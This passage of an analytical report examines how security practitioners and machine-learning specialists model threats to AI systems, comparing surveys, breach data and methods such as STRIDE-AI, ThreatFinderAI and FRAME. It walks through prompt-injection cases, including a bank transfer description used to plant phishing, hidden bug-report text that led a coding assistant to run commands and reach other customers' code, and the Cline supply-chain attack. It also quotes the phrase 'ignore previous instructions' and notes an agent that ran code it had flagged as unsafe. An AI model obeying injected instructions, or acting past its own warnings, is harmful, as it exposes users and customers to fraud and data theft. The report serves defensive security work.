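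Poor coordination between the two fields can leave known flaws in place. Sinha and colleagues mention researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw. Security teams have established procedures for warning everyone affected by a flaw, and these might have helped.

Some people instead want separate reporting centres and reward schemes for AI flaws. They argue that AI is fundamentally different and that forcing it into the structures of cybersecurity could hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which component is AI and will take the easiest route. That is a good reason for somebody to examine the whole system, but it doesn't mean one team has to do everything. Two specialist teams could share a diagram and meet to look for attacks that cross between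 their parts, though they may be too busy to meet.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also think that AI red teams concentrate too much on models and ignore experience from cybersecurity. They want teams to start before development, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue through seven stages until the system is retired. Their teams would include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field as well as technical staff. This approach would catch kinds of harm that no STRIDE table covers, but each extra person and stage adds hours of work.

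### The case for mixed threat modelling

Gekker and colleagues apply the argument to threat modelling. Their July 2026 agenda draws on a workshop with 14 participants and interviews with senior figures in AI and security. One of its ten most cost-effective priorities is to model how an AI agent could attack the computers that host it, for example after an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection. They want both ML researchers and cybersecurity practitioners to do this work.

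The argument for combining the two teams is that ML researchers understand how models behave and tend to think in terms of benchmarks, while security practitioners know how to analyse a particular system and show that an attack works. A threat model made without security practitioners might be too abstract to use, and one made without ML researchers might miss how the threats will change as models improve.

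Security and machine-learning teams could plausibly fill each other's gaps, but Gekker and colleagues don't test this. Workshop participants ranked the priorities, but individual experts wrote the detailed advice, so the call for mixed teams isn't a workshop finding. It also appears in a section about AI agents attacking their hosts, not about machine-learning systems in general. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, as the paper discloses. This affiliation matters more for the paper's recommendations on red-teaming than for its call for mixed teams.

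No published study seems to have compared mixed teams with single-discipline teams on the same machine-learning system. In Tuma and colleagues' study, the security-trained staff and the novice developers never worked together. Nobody yet knows how many more threats a mixed team finds, or whether it finds more than a single security practitioner who is well trained in machine learning.

Mixed teams are at least feasible. In the survey for *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, 51.8% of organisations said they had a cross-discipline team for responsible AI. Such teams may deal mainly with fairness or legal compliance, though, and the survey didn't test how well they worked. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming for generative AI, found that resistance and inertia within organisations often sidelined red teamers, and the same could happen to a mixed team.

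### What a mixed team costs

A mixed team can solve one problem and worsen another. At the company with 200 systems, for example, the only machine-learning expert has less than half the hours needed to lead the threat models for its 50 machine-learning systems.

If the other experts led these threat models instead, the machine-learning expert would only need to prepare for and join the threat session. Preparation takes four hours and the session takes eight, so the expert would spend 12 hours per system, or 600 hours a year on all 50. The expert could then contribute to every machine-learning system and still have 1,000 hours left.

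But those 600 hours add to the 13,800 that the company already needed for its 200 systems. The new total of 14,400 hours is exactly what nine experts can supply, so they would have no spare time to clear a backlog. The company would have better threat models for its machine-learning systems, but waits would be longer for all of its systems.

Using the company's own data scientists would put less strain on the security team. In the 45-hour Toreon project, the diagram session, threat session and review took 18 hours, so sending one data scientist to all three for each of the 50 systems would take 900 hours a year. Developers often attend these meetings anyway, so much of that time might not be extra. The data scientists would still need to know something about attacks, and they have their own deadlines. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said projects left "no time nor energy" for security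 defences.

Hiring specialists in both fields avoids some of these problems, if the company can find and afford them. A participant at a defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. The companies that most want such people compete with each other to hire them. Gekker and colleagues want elite red teams to cover both conventional security and AI, but acknowledge that few people can imitate the most capable attackers.

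Mink and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, in which companies support "champions", enthusiastic members of the ML team who promote security among their colleagues. Studies of ordinary software teams have found that champions help developers talk to security staff and adopt defences. Champions may lack the expertise to defend a model themselves, so Mink and colleagues also recommend a specialist role. For companies that can't afford one, they suggest having someone on the security team who understands machine learning better than the rest. That person could at least handle simple measures, such as removing sensitive records from the training data.

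### Training as a one-off cost

Training could do more than mixed teams to relieve both limits, because the company doesn't have to repeat it for every system. A week's course for the other eight experts would take 320 hours. With the 13,800 hours of threat modelling, the first year's total would be 14,120 hours, which nine experts can just about manage. If the course worked, any of the nine could analyse a machine-learning system without a second expert, though they would need occasional refreshers as new attacks appear.

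It is unclear whether a week is enough. Mink and colleagues gave their participants a definition of adversarial machine learning and several examples, but some immediately misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. A video and a quiz may therefore leave people confident but wrong. A course with a knowledgeable teacher would take up the time of the one expert whom everybody already needs.

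Existing courses offered the participants little help. Company security training covered passwords and phishing, and nobody reported learning about attacks on models from it. Three participants had come across the subject at university and could each name at least one threat, but none of them could describe a concrete defence, which a threat model also needs.

There is also little evidence on what better training would achieve. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed students before and after two hacking exercises and found that more of them saw machine learning and security as connected afterwards. They measured attitudes but did not test whether the students had become better at finding threats such as the attack in the PDF, which is what a company would want to know.

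## Do attacks on machine learning matter enough in practice for the gap to count?

Stealing a password is usually easier than working out which input will fool a classifier. If attacks against models are rare and most of the harm to machine-learning systems comes through conventional weaknesses, a security practitioner who knows no machine learning will still find most of the threats that matter. In that case, the company with 200 systems should spend the 320 hours on its backlog rather than on a week's course on attacks against models.

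### Few practitioners had met an attack on a model

*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a 2022 survey of 139 people who worked with machine learning, supports this objection. Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent their AI systems or workflows. Only 5 of the 24, or 3.6% of the whole sample, clearly described an attack on a model. Another 10 described data breaches or other apparently conventional attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other 9 gave too little detail to tell.

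Some of the five may not have been attacks. Two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The most detailed case was one of poisoning. A partner company's staff, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. An analyst who knows no machine learning can still worry about resentful staff, but might not realise how much damage bad labels can do.

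Conventional threats also came up more often than attacks on models, by 35 mentions to 21, when the researchers asked participants about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attacks. Another 52 mentions concerned data but were often too vague to classify. Only 17.2% of participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, while about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

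The 40 participants who said they knew about adversarial machine learning rated the real attacks in the survey as significantly more relevant than the other 99 did. They were not significantly more worried about a fake attack that the researchers included as a check, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. This suggests that they could tell a plausible threat from an implausible one and weren't just more anxious in general. They also had more protective measures in place.

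However, the more knowledgeable participants were not significantly more likely to have encountered an attack. Perhaps knowledge makes people worry about something that rarely happens, or less knowledgeable people underrate a real danger. People who were already worried may also have studied the subject for that reason. The survey relied on participants to rate their own knowledge.

### What outsiders can reach

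Attacks on models may be rare because attackers can't get the access they need. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the access that research papers assume with what 271 practitioners said their systems allowed. The table shows how many of these systems gave outsiders enough access for each attack.

| Attack | What the outsider needs | Share of respondents |
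|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The final training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through the training data | The final training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion using the model's parameters | The parameters, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Inferring attributes of the training data | The parameters | 4.8% |
| Evasion, extraction or membership inference by querying | A way to submit inputs, usually with the outputs visible | 34.6% to 37.3% |

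A quarter of respondents (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. Overlooking all of these attacks in such a system might do little harm.

Research papers also tend to assume more generous access than companies allow. Of 11 papers on evasion by querying, 8 described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed outsiders no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.6%) or an unlimited number (15.6%). However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, which is the case for about 24% of respondents.

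The figures for poisoning are probably too low. At least 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models from other organisations, and those models could already contain a backdoor.

Grosse and colleagues also point out that they could only ask about access that practitioners knew of. A data scientist at the online marketplace might honestly answer that no outsider can affect the training data, even though every buyer's report goes into it. The survey therefore can't measure how many companies have overlooked this kind of access.

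Respondents who knew about AI security gave outsiders about as much access as other respondents did, which weakens the case for training. Grosse and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as the business model, determine who gets access. A company that sells predictions has to let its customers send queries, even if its analysts know about model extraction, though they could still limit or monitor the queries.

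### Where the surveys stop

Neither survey covers a case like the e-mail company's. Both leave out prompt injection, and Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. An attacker may need only a way to get some text into a language model's input, rather than its parameters, its training data or hundreds of queries.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (2026), Vissers and Van hamme describe a test on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to an account, with instructions for the model in the transfer's description field. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description, and an attacker could use those instructions to deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attack was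 entirely ML-specific, because the transfer was valid and nobody broke into anything. However, this was a test by a security company with an interest in the problem, rather than an attack by criminals.

The instructions may also come from a business partner. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company had used the prompts to counter abuse. An analyst who considers only criminals and dishonest customers would miss this source.

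Prompt injections are now easy to find on the open web, though most are crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Many of the injections tried to keep AI systems away from a site's content, detect those systems or get them to praise something. When the researchers had 13 models summarise such pages, the models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or less when the input kept the page's structure.

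These results provide little evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The researchers searched for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they would have missed subtler wording. Also, a model that only writes summaries has few ways to do damage. Criminals are already developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

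### Recent breaches still look mostly conventional

Newer data still support the objection. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). The most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, both of which a competent security practitioner would look for.

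Attacks on the models themselves seem to have cost more than the average breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss at $4.99 million for all breaches, $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. A few very expensive cases can raise such averages, and companies that run large AI systems may have more to lose from any breach. In the same source, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI, which is again a conventional failing.

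A breach at the German web host Mittwald shows that an attack on an AI product can be conventional. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that attackers exploited a flaw in the MCP server through which customers could connect AI assistants to their accounts. They compromised 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days. The company suspects that the attackers used AI tools to work faster, but nothing it reported suggests that they had to fool a model.

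### When one attack uses both

The attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, is harder to classify. Its developers used an AI bot to sort bug reports. In February 2026, a security researcher publicly showed that an attacker could combine prompt injection against this bot with weaknesses in how the project built its software and handled its credentials. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), somebody used the same flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For eight hours, every developer who updated the tool also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for. Snyk notes that each technique in the chain was already well understood.

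Professional penetration testers have found similar combinations in commercial products. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests that their team at IBM Research did in 2025. The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and proposes fixes. The attack went as follows:

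1. Someone with no special rights posts a bug report containing instructions that are invisible on the web page but present in the text the model reads.
2. The project's owner sees an ordinary report and tags it for the assistant.
3. The model follows the hidden instructions and uses its command-line tool.
4. The tool accepts only approved commands, but some of these can start other programs, so the attacker gains control of the environment where the assistant runs.
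5. That environment is poorly isolated and can reach stored copies of other customers' code.

The developers had considered security, but their assumptions came from ordinary software. They told the testers that users who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". They relied on the list of approved commands and trusted the cloud infrastructure because it had hosted other applications safely. The infrastructure's monitoring did not flag the attack, which appeared to come from a trusted internal service.

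The second product, a platform for building agents, had mainly conventional problems. Users could run any code in a badly isolated environment, where the testers found internal certificates and data from earlier sessions. The model flagged one piece of code as potentially unsafe, then ran it anyway. But a debugging page let users run code without going through the model, so a practitioner who knew no machine learning could have found the main flaw.

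Two products are too few to show how common these problems are. The testers could also read the first product's source code, although they think a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside.

The next table gives a rough guess at what each kind of specialist would notice in these five cases when working alone.

| Case | Kind | Security practitioner | Specialist in attacks on models |
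|---|---|---|---|
| Mittwald's server | Conventional | A flaw in a server that customers can reach | Probably nothing |
| Agent-building platform | Mainly conventional | Users can run any code, with poor isolation | The model may run code it considers unsafe |
| Bunq's assistant | ML-specific | Probably nothing, since the transfer is valid | The model reads text written by strangers |
| Cline's bot | Combined | Weak handling of builds and credentials | The bot may obey a bug report |
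| GitHub assistant | Combined | Risky commands and poor isolation | The model may obey hidden text |

### Why the combined cases matter most

Combined attacks seem at first to support the objection. A combined attack fails if any of its steps fails, so a security practitioner who had never heard of prompt injection could have stopped the attack on Cline by fixing the credentials. If 60 of every 100 attacks on a company were conventional, 30 combined and 10 ML-specific, fixing every conventional flaw would stop 90 of them. Security practitioners also know most of the defences that Eykholt and colleagues recommend, such as better isolation, tighter permissions and more logging.

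Nobody fixes every flaw, so analysts rank them by who can exploit them and what could happen next. Poor isolation looks minor if only the company's own code runs in that environment, but it becomes urgent once a stranger can control what runs there through a bug report. A specialist in models could make the opposite mistake, rating the hidden instructions as a nuisance because they don't know what the assistant's tools can reach. If the security practitioner underrated the flaw and put off fixing it in half of the combined cases, they would stop 75 attacks instead of 90. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lack of knowledge can let through more than the ML-specific attacks alone.

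An attack can also run in the other order, starting with a conventional flaw that gives access and then using the model to cause harm. An attacker who steals one employee's password at the e-mail company might be able to edit only a folder of background notes. But if the model reads those notes whenever it writes a report, instructions placed there could reach every customer. Both kinds of expert might miss this risk, the security practitioner because the folder holds no confidential data and the specialist in models by assuming that only trusted staff can edit it.

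Published records of software flaws suggest that such combinations are common. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories that mention language-model software. They found no new types of coding flaw, which again supports the objection. But of the 100 advisories they studied closely, 18 involved prompt injection, and 13 of those also involved a model with too much power or a program that trusted the model's output. The sample is skewed because developers publish advisories for flaws in a software package, and wouldn't normally publish one for a model's general tendency to follow instructions in a document.

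*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) shows a similar pattern for a single product. It sorts 470 advisories by stage of attack. The researchers took five stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, and had to add only one, for manipulating the text the model works from.

Testing the model alone would not reveal these chains either. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025), Nguyen and Husain tried 13 attacks, including prompt injection and SQL injection, on agents built with five models. With the same models, the agents refused 52.3% of the attacks on one software framework and 30.8% on another. The models are now old, so the rates matter less than the gap between the frameworks.

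### Attacks that nobody records

Companies can report only the attacks they notice, and the data scientists in Mink and colleagues' study weren't monitoring their models for attacks. In the survey behind IBM's 2025 report, 8% of organisations didn't know whether anyone had compromised their AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. If all of them had suffered a breach, the share with a breach would have been 21% instead of 13%. Similarly, if all nine vague answers in the 2022 survey had described attacks on models, the share of participants who had encountered one would rise from 3.6% to about 10%.

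Ordinary security tests may not fill this gap. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers of AI systems have to look for more than unauthorised access. A tester who looked only for that would pass the marketplace's classifier despite the phone seller's false reports. When someone does find a flaw, the record may leave out the model's part in it, because advisories have no field for this. Shifat and colleagues therefore had to check 133 software packages by hand to see which were built around language models.

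Publicity distorts the record in the other direction, because a new trick against an AI agent makes a better story than another stolen password. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in ten days in July 2026. Those were demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals do the same.

A company that wants to know about its own systems must first record what its models read and do. Eykholt and colleagues found that logs didn't always capture agents' internal activity. The monitoring around the GitHub assistant missed the testers' attack, so it could have missed earlier ones too.

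## Do threat catalogues and methods built for machine learning make up for missing knowledge?

An analyst who has never heard of membership inference could still find it in a threat catalogue, where specialists write down the known attacks on machine learning for everyone else to look up. As with training, the work of writing a catalogue doesn't grow with the number of systems a company has, and nobody has to memorise the contents.

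Security practitioners already have a kind of catalogue for conventional threats in the threat trees of the STRIDE reference book. They have less help with machine-learning models. Shostack wrote in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) that he would not generally expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks, a form of evasion that adds noise to an input, "without special training".

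Three catalogues come up most often:

- MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' techniques by the stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact.
- OWASP, a foundation best known for its list of web application flaws, publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first. OWASP's AI Exchange is a broader guide that also covers other kinds of AI.
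- The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) publishes a risk analysis organised around the architecture of a machine-learning system.

An analyst who uses a threat catalogue still has to do the analysis. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS has no assessment steps and that OWASP's top ten covers only language models. The analyst must work out which entries apply, and that can be harder than it looks. For example, a list that Microsoft published shortly before Shostack's post includes an attack that adds noise to an X-ray so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal. Microsoft says this takes no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because an attacker who had altered a scan would still need permission to put it back in the clinic's image store. The attack is real, but an analyst needs a diagram of the system to tell how easy it is.

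### STRIDE for data and models

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapted the STRIDE checklist to the assets of a machine-learning system. They called their method STRIDE-AI, a name that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz later gave to a different framework. Mauri and Damiani's method borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and the consequences. The analyst goes through the assets at each stage of the life cycle, asks how each could fail, and works out which security property the failure would violate. The analyst then matches that property to one of the six STRIDE threat types.

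Take the buyers' reports that the online marketplace uses to retrain its fraud classifier. An analyst might fill in the table like this:

| Property | How the reports could fail | Threat type | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | They don't come from real buyers | Spoofing | A seller opens hundreds of accounts |
| Integrity | They label honest listings as fraud | Tampering | The seller reports rivals' listings |
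| Non-repudiation | Nobody can trace which reports changed the classifier | Repudiation | The company keeps no record of each week's training data |
| Confidentiality | Outsiders learn which listings are in the training data | Information disclosure | Someone queries the classifier (membership inference) |
| Availability | The company can't use them for retraining | Denial of service | Someone floods the system with junk reports |
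| Authorisation | Outsiders decide what counts as fraud | Elevation of privilege | The company retrains on reports that no moderator has checked |

Using plain STRIDE, the analyst thought of someone altering a report on its way to the company. It is more useful to start from the failure and ask who could make the labels wrong. Buyers are an obvious answer, even to someone who has never heard of data poisoning. But the analyst has to know that the reports become labels, and would struggle to fill in the confidentiality row without having heard of membership inference.

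The evidence for the method is limited because Mauri and Damiani evaluated it on a single use case without outside users. Analysts also have to do all the matching by hand. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) make both criticisms in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, which presents ThreatFinderAI, a free tool that automates the matching.

### From a labelled diagram to a list of threats

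ThreatFinderAI works as follows:

1. The user names the most important asset and what it needs, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system. Besides the usual arrows and trust boundaries, the tool offers 72 symbols for AI assets, each with a label that a program can read.
3. The tool reads the labels and lists the assets.
4. It looks up those assets in ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange or a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and returns the matching threats.
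5. The user goes through the suggestions and adds the relevant ones to the threat model.
6. The tool suggests defences for the chosen threats.

A user who picks the symbol for training data will see data poisoning among the suggested threats without having to think of it. Von der Assen and colleagues also tell users to include the collection of training data in the diagram even if another company did it, which could stop an analyst from overlooking the data behind a rented model. An optional step estimates financial losses.

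They tested the tool on the design of a real platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts first made a threat model without the tool. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They found 44 threats. The tool's catalogue held 96, including all 44.

Seven people then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and made their own threat models with the tool. None of them reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The four experts judged the results:

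| Background | Knowledge of AI | Found every relevant threat |
|---|---|---|
| Data science (master's) | Practical | Yes |
| Data science (master's) | Practical | Yes |
| Software systems (bachelor's) | Theoretical | Yes |
| Software systems (bachelor's) | Theoretical | No |
| Information systems (bachelor's) | Little or none | No |
| Pharmacy (master's) | Little or none | Yes |
| Law (master's) | Little or none | No |

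The pharmacist's success is the most surprising, because a limited understanding of AI systems had made it hard for the pharmacist to identify the assets. In the newspaper study, by comparison, the average student team using STRIDE found only 36% of the threats on the researchers' list.

The two results aren't comparable, though, because the students had to think of concrete attacks, whereas ThreatFinderAI's users only had to recognise threats already in the catalogue. Somebody who selected all 96 threats without reading them would also have found every relevant one. If only the 44 were relevant, that person's precision would be 44/96, or 0.46. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report their users' precision, but they note that users still had to discard less relevant threats.

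The overlap between the experts' list and the catalogue is also weaker evidence than it seems. The experts compiled their threats from industry reports and academic papers, the kind of material that goes into a catalogue, so an attack absent from the published sources could be absent from both lists.

A better test would give one group the tool, another a plain printout of the 96 threats and a third only STRIDE, then count both missed and irrelevant threats. It would also include security practitioners. The seven users lacked security knowledge, so even a perfect score from them would be little evidence of how people who know security but not machine learning would perform.

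### Three methods on the e-mail system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared methods on a system whose threats nobody had chosen to suit the tool. Their literature search returned 337 papers, eight of which described suitable methods. They applied three of these methods to the four model-assisted processes in the e-mail system. The three were AIaaS, which gives STRIDE-based threat lists for groups of assets such as data and models; ADMIn, which starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs; and ThreatFinderAI.

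They compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. One category, which concerns weaknesses in how a system stores text for searching, didn't apply. The table shows which of the other nine each method covered.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | | X | X |
| Sensitive information disclosure | X | X | X |
| Supply chain | | | |
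| Data and model poisoning | X | X | X |
| Improper output handling | | | |
| Excessive agency | | | |
| System prompt leakage | | | |
| Misinformation | | | |
| Unbounded consumption | X | X | X |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI did best, with four out of nine. The gap in supply-chain threats matters a lot for a company that depends so heavily on suppliers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the methods had explicit elements for components such as third-party machine-learning libraries in its catalogue or diagrams, so an analyst can't draw these components or look up the threats to them.

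Excessive agency means a model has more power than its job requires. It allowed penetration testers who attacked the GitHub assistant to reach other customers' code through a hidden instruction. The missing categories mostly concern what happens around the model rather than inside it, so an analyst who relied on these methods could miss combined attacks that need both kinds of expertise.

The count of four out of nine may be a little low, because the researchers left a category blank whenever the match was unclear. The reference list, OWASP's ten headings, is itself a catalogue. An analyst who worked through it would have considered all nine applicable categories, though not necessarily found a concrete attack for any of them. For a small company that rents a language model, working through the list may be a better way to start than any of the three methods.

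Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods on seven questions, including how well each identified important threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on every question. But the developers hadn't used any of the methods. They had only read the report on the results, which included the OWASP comparison, so their ratings of effort are guesses, and the coverage results may have influenced their other ratings. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people, such as employees who trust a model's output too readily.

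### A questionnaire and a risk score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) replaces the diagram with a questionnaire for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. Of its 33 questions, 11 cover how much harm various attacks would do, 18 cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder for a chosen attacker, and four cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field.

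A language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. For a model that ranks product reviews, one question is how easily an attacker could influence the labels, for example by "providing feedback if the reviews are helpful". An example like this could remind a data scientist at the marketplace to count buyers' reports.

FRAME then scores 78 variants of attack from 0 to 10. For an attack that works only through digital inputs, the score is:

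risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

Suppose a dishonest seller wants to word a fraudulent listing so that the marketplace's classifier lets it through. FRAME multiplies the scores for the conditions that this attack depends on. Suppose the scores are 1 because posting a listing is very easy, 0.5 because the company checks new listings only lightly, 0.5 because developers hand-picked some of the model's features, and 0.4 because the seller can see only whether the classifier hid the listing. The product of these invented scores is 0.1.

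Next, FRAME takes the logarithm of each attack's product and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. If the products range from 0.0001 to 0.1, the seller's attack, at 0.1, gets 1. Poisoning the classifier with false reports depends on more conditions, such as how often the company retrains, so its product might be 0.01, for a feasibility of 0.67.

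If published attacks like the seller's succeed 70% of the time and the company rates the harm at 0.9, the risk is 10 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 6.3. A poisoning attack with the same success rate and harm would score 4.2.

The formula always gives the easiest attack a feasibility of 1, however well the company protects its system, so a score of 6 may not mean the same thing for two different systems. An answer that scores 0 also removes every attack that depends on it, so one mistaken answer can hide a real threat.

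The success rates come from a database that ChatGPT compiled from published papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of its records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, so the database has less data on other fields. If no record matches a system exactly, FRAME uses less similar records and gives them less weight.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real applications: two that rank reviews and images for online shops, one that judges how relevant products are to a search, a malware filter for e-mail, and two that manage traffic in mobile and satellite networks. For the review-ranking model, the top risk, with a score of 5.984, was an attacker who keeps submitting versions of a review until one ranks highly. They then recalculated the scores as if the company had retrained the model on examples of such attacks. The score for that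 risk fell to 1.795, and attacks that slow the system down moved to the top. A company could use the recalculated scores to decide what to fix next.

People who worked on the six systems generally agreed with FRAME's choice of top threats. Three experts in adversarial machine learning gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. But they judged FRAME's ranking without first being asked to list the threats themselves, so the high marks don't show how many threats FRAME missed.

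The list of attacks leaves out at least one, prompt injection. The questionnaire lets users choose "LLM" as the type of task, so the e-mail company could fill it in and get a ranked list of threats, but the list would not include the malicious PDF, however the developers answered.

### Analysing the product once

Each time a new attack appears, an analyst who works from a catalogue has to go back over the product to see whether the attack applies. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose analysing the product once and reusing the result for every later attack.

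In the first phase, analysts record what an attacker could do to each of the eight types of AI asset. The method distinguishes nine capabilities:

- Four concern reading. The attacker can see all of an asset, see part of it, infer something about it, or only observe when the system uses it.
- Four concern writing. The attacker can change an asset freely, change it within limits, influence it indirectly, or contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest.
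- The last is the ability to block access to the asset.

"Contribute" is the capability that conventional analysis is most likely to miss. Buyers at the marketplace can contribute to the training data, and customers of the e-mail company can contribute to the model's input. A security practitioner can work out who has this capability without knowing what an attacker might do with it.

When an asset comes from outside the company, such as a rented model, analysts record what they assume an attacker could have done to it, and why. They might trust a model more because its supplier has a good reputation or because records show where the training data came from. The company can reuse these assumptions for other products that use the same model, as long as the reasons still hold.

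In the second phase, someone who understands attacks on models describes each attack by the weakest capabilities it requires. For example, a backdoor attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs. Analysts compare these requirements with the capabilities they recorded in the first phase, and a stronger capability than necessary also meets the requirement. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have built a program that does the comparison.

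Suppose the marketplace analysed its classifier before anyone there had heard of backdoors. The record would show that outsiders can contribute reports to the training data and write their own listings. When a specialist later added backdoors to the list of attacks, the program would immediately find a match. If the company with 200 systems had such records for its 50 machine-learning systems, it could check all of them against a new attack without reopening any diagrams.

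This is the only one of these methods that directly addresses both limits. It separates the work that requires knowledge of machine learning from the work that requires knowledge of the product, and it makes the product work reusable. But Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues support it only with worked examples, such as an assistant that searches a company's documents and an agent that writes code. They don't report how long the analysis takes or how many threats it misses. Reuse also saves time only when the attacks change, because somebody has to update the record if the company retrains the model on new data or gives an agent another tool.

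### What people still have to do

Each of these methods depends on a person describing the system correctly. ThreatFinderAI can't suggest threats to an asset that nobody drew, and FRAME relies on its users' answers. Users in the ThreatFinderAI experiment were given a description of the platform, but at the Dutch organisations that Verreydt and colleagues interviewed, such documents were usually missing or outdated. A catalogue may therefore help people name attacks more than it helps them learn facts about their own system, such as "every report becomes training data within a week".

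Somebody also has to discard the threats that don't apply, which is risky without knowledge of machine learning. Von der Assen and colleagues describe a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. An architect drew the planned system, which would combine the firm's customer records with case files from another company. ThreatFinderAI found ten assets. The firm cared most about confidentiality, which narrowed the list to four assets, and the architect focused on customer information. After another filter removed threats from the development stage, three threats remained: customer data could leak through the prompt, through the model's output or from the existing customer database.

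Every step was reasonable, but prompt injection was not among the three. The architect had set the case files aside because they came from a third party and weren't critical to the firm. If the model reads those files, someone who can add text to one of them might be able to make the model reveal customer information in a letter. A specialist in attacks on models would probably have looked at the case files first.

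Reviewing the suggestions also takes time. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of ThreatFinderAI's 96 threats, one system would take eight hours, and the company's 50 machine-learning systems would take 400 hours a year. That is less than the 600 hours its machine-learning expert would spend preparing for and attending every threat session, and any of the nine experts could do the review. But the review is extra work for a team that has only 600 hours to spare.

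Finally, somebody has to keep the catalogue current. ThreatFinderAI stores each catalogue as a file, which can become out of date when the original changes. FRAME's database of success rates can grow automatically as researchers publish new papers, but its list of attacks came from a literature review and expert advice, so a person has to add any new kind of attack. If the company's machine-learning expert spent two hours a week updating the catalogue, the work would take about 100 hours a year for all 50 systems. That would leave the expert time to check the diagrams and discarded threats for the riskiest systems.

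## Can language models take over the experts' work?

People using a threat catalogue must still describe the system, discard the threats that don't apply and add new attacks. A language model could help with all of this and might ease both limits. It can read a system's code in minutes, which would let a company analyse far more systems than nine experts can. Its training text covers both security and machine learning, so the same model could spot a badly protected database and a way to poison the system's training data.

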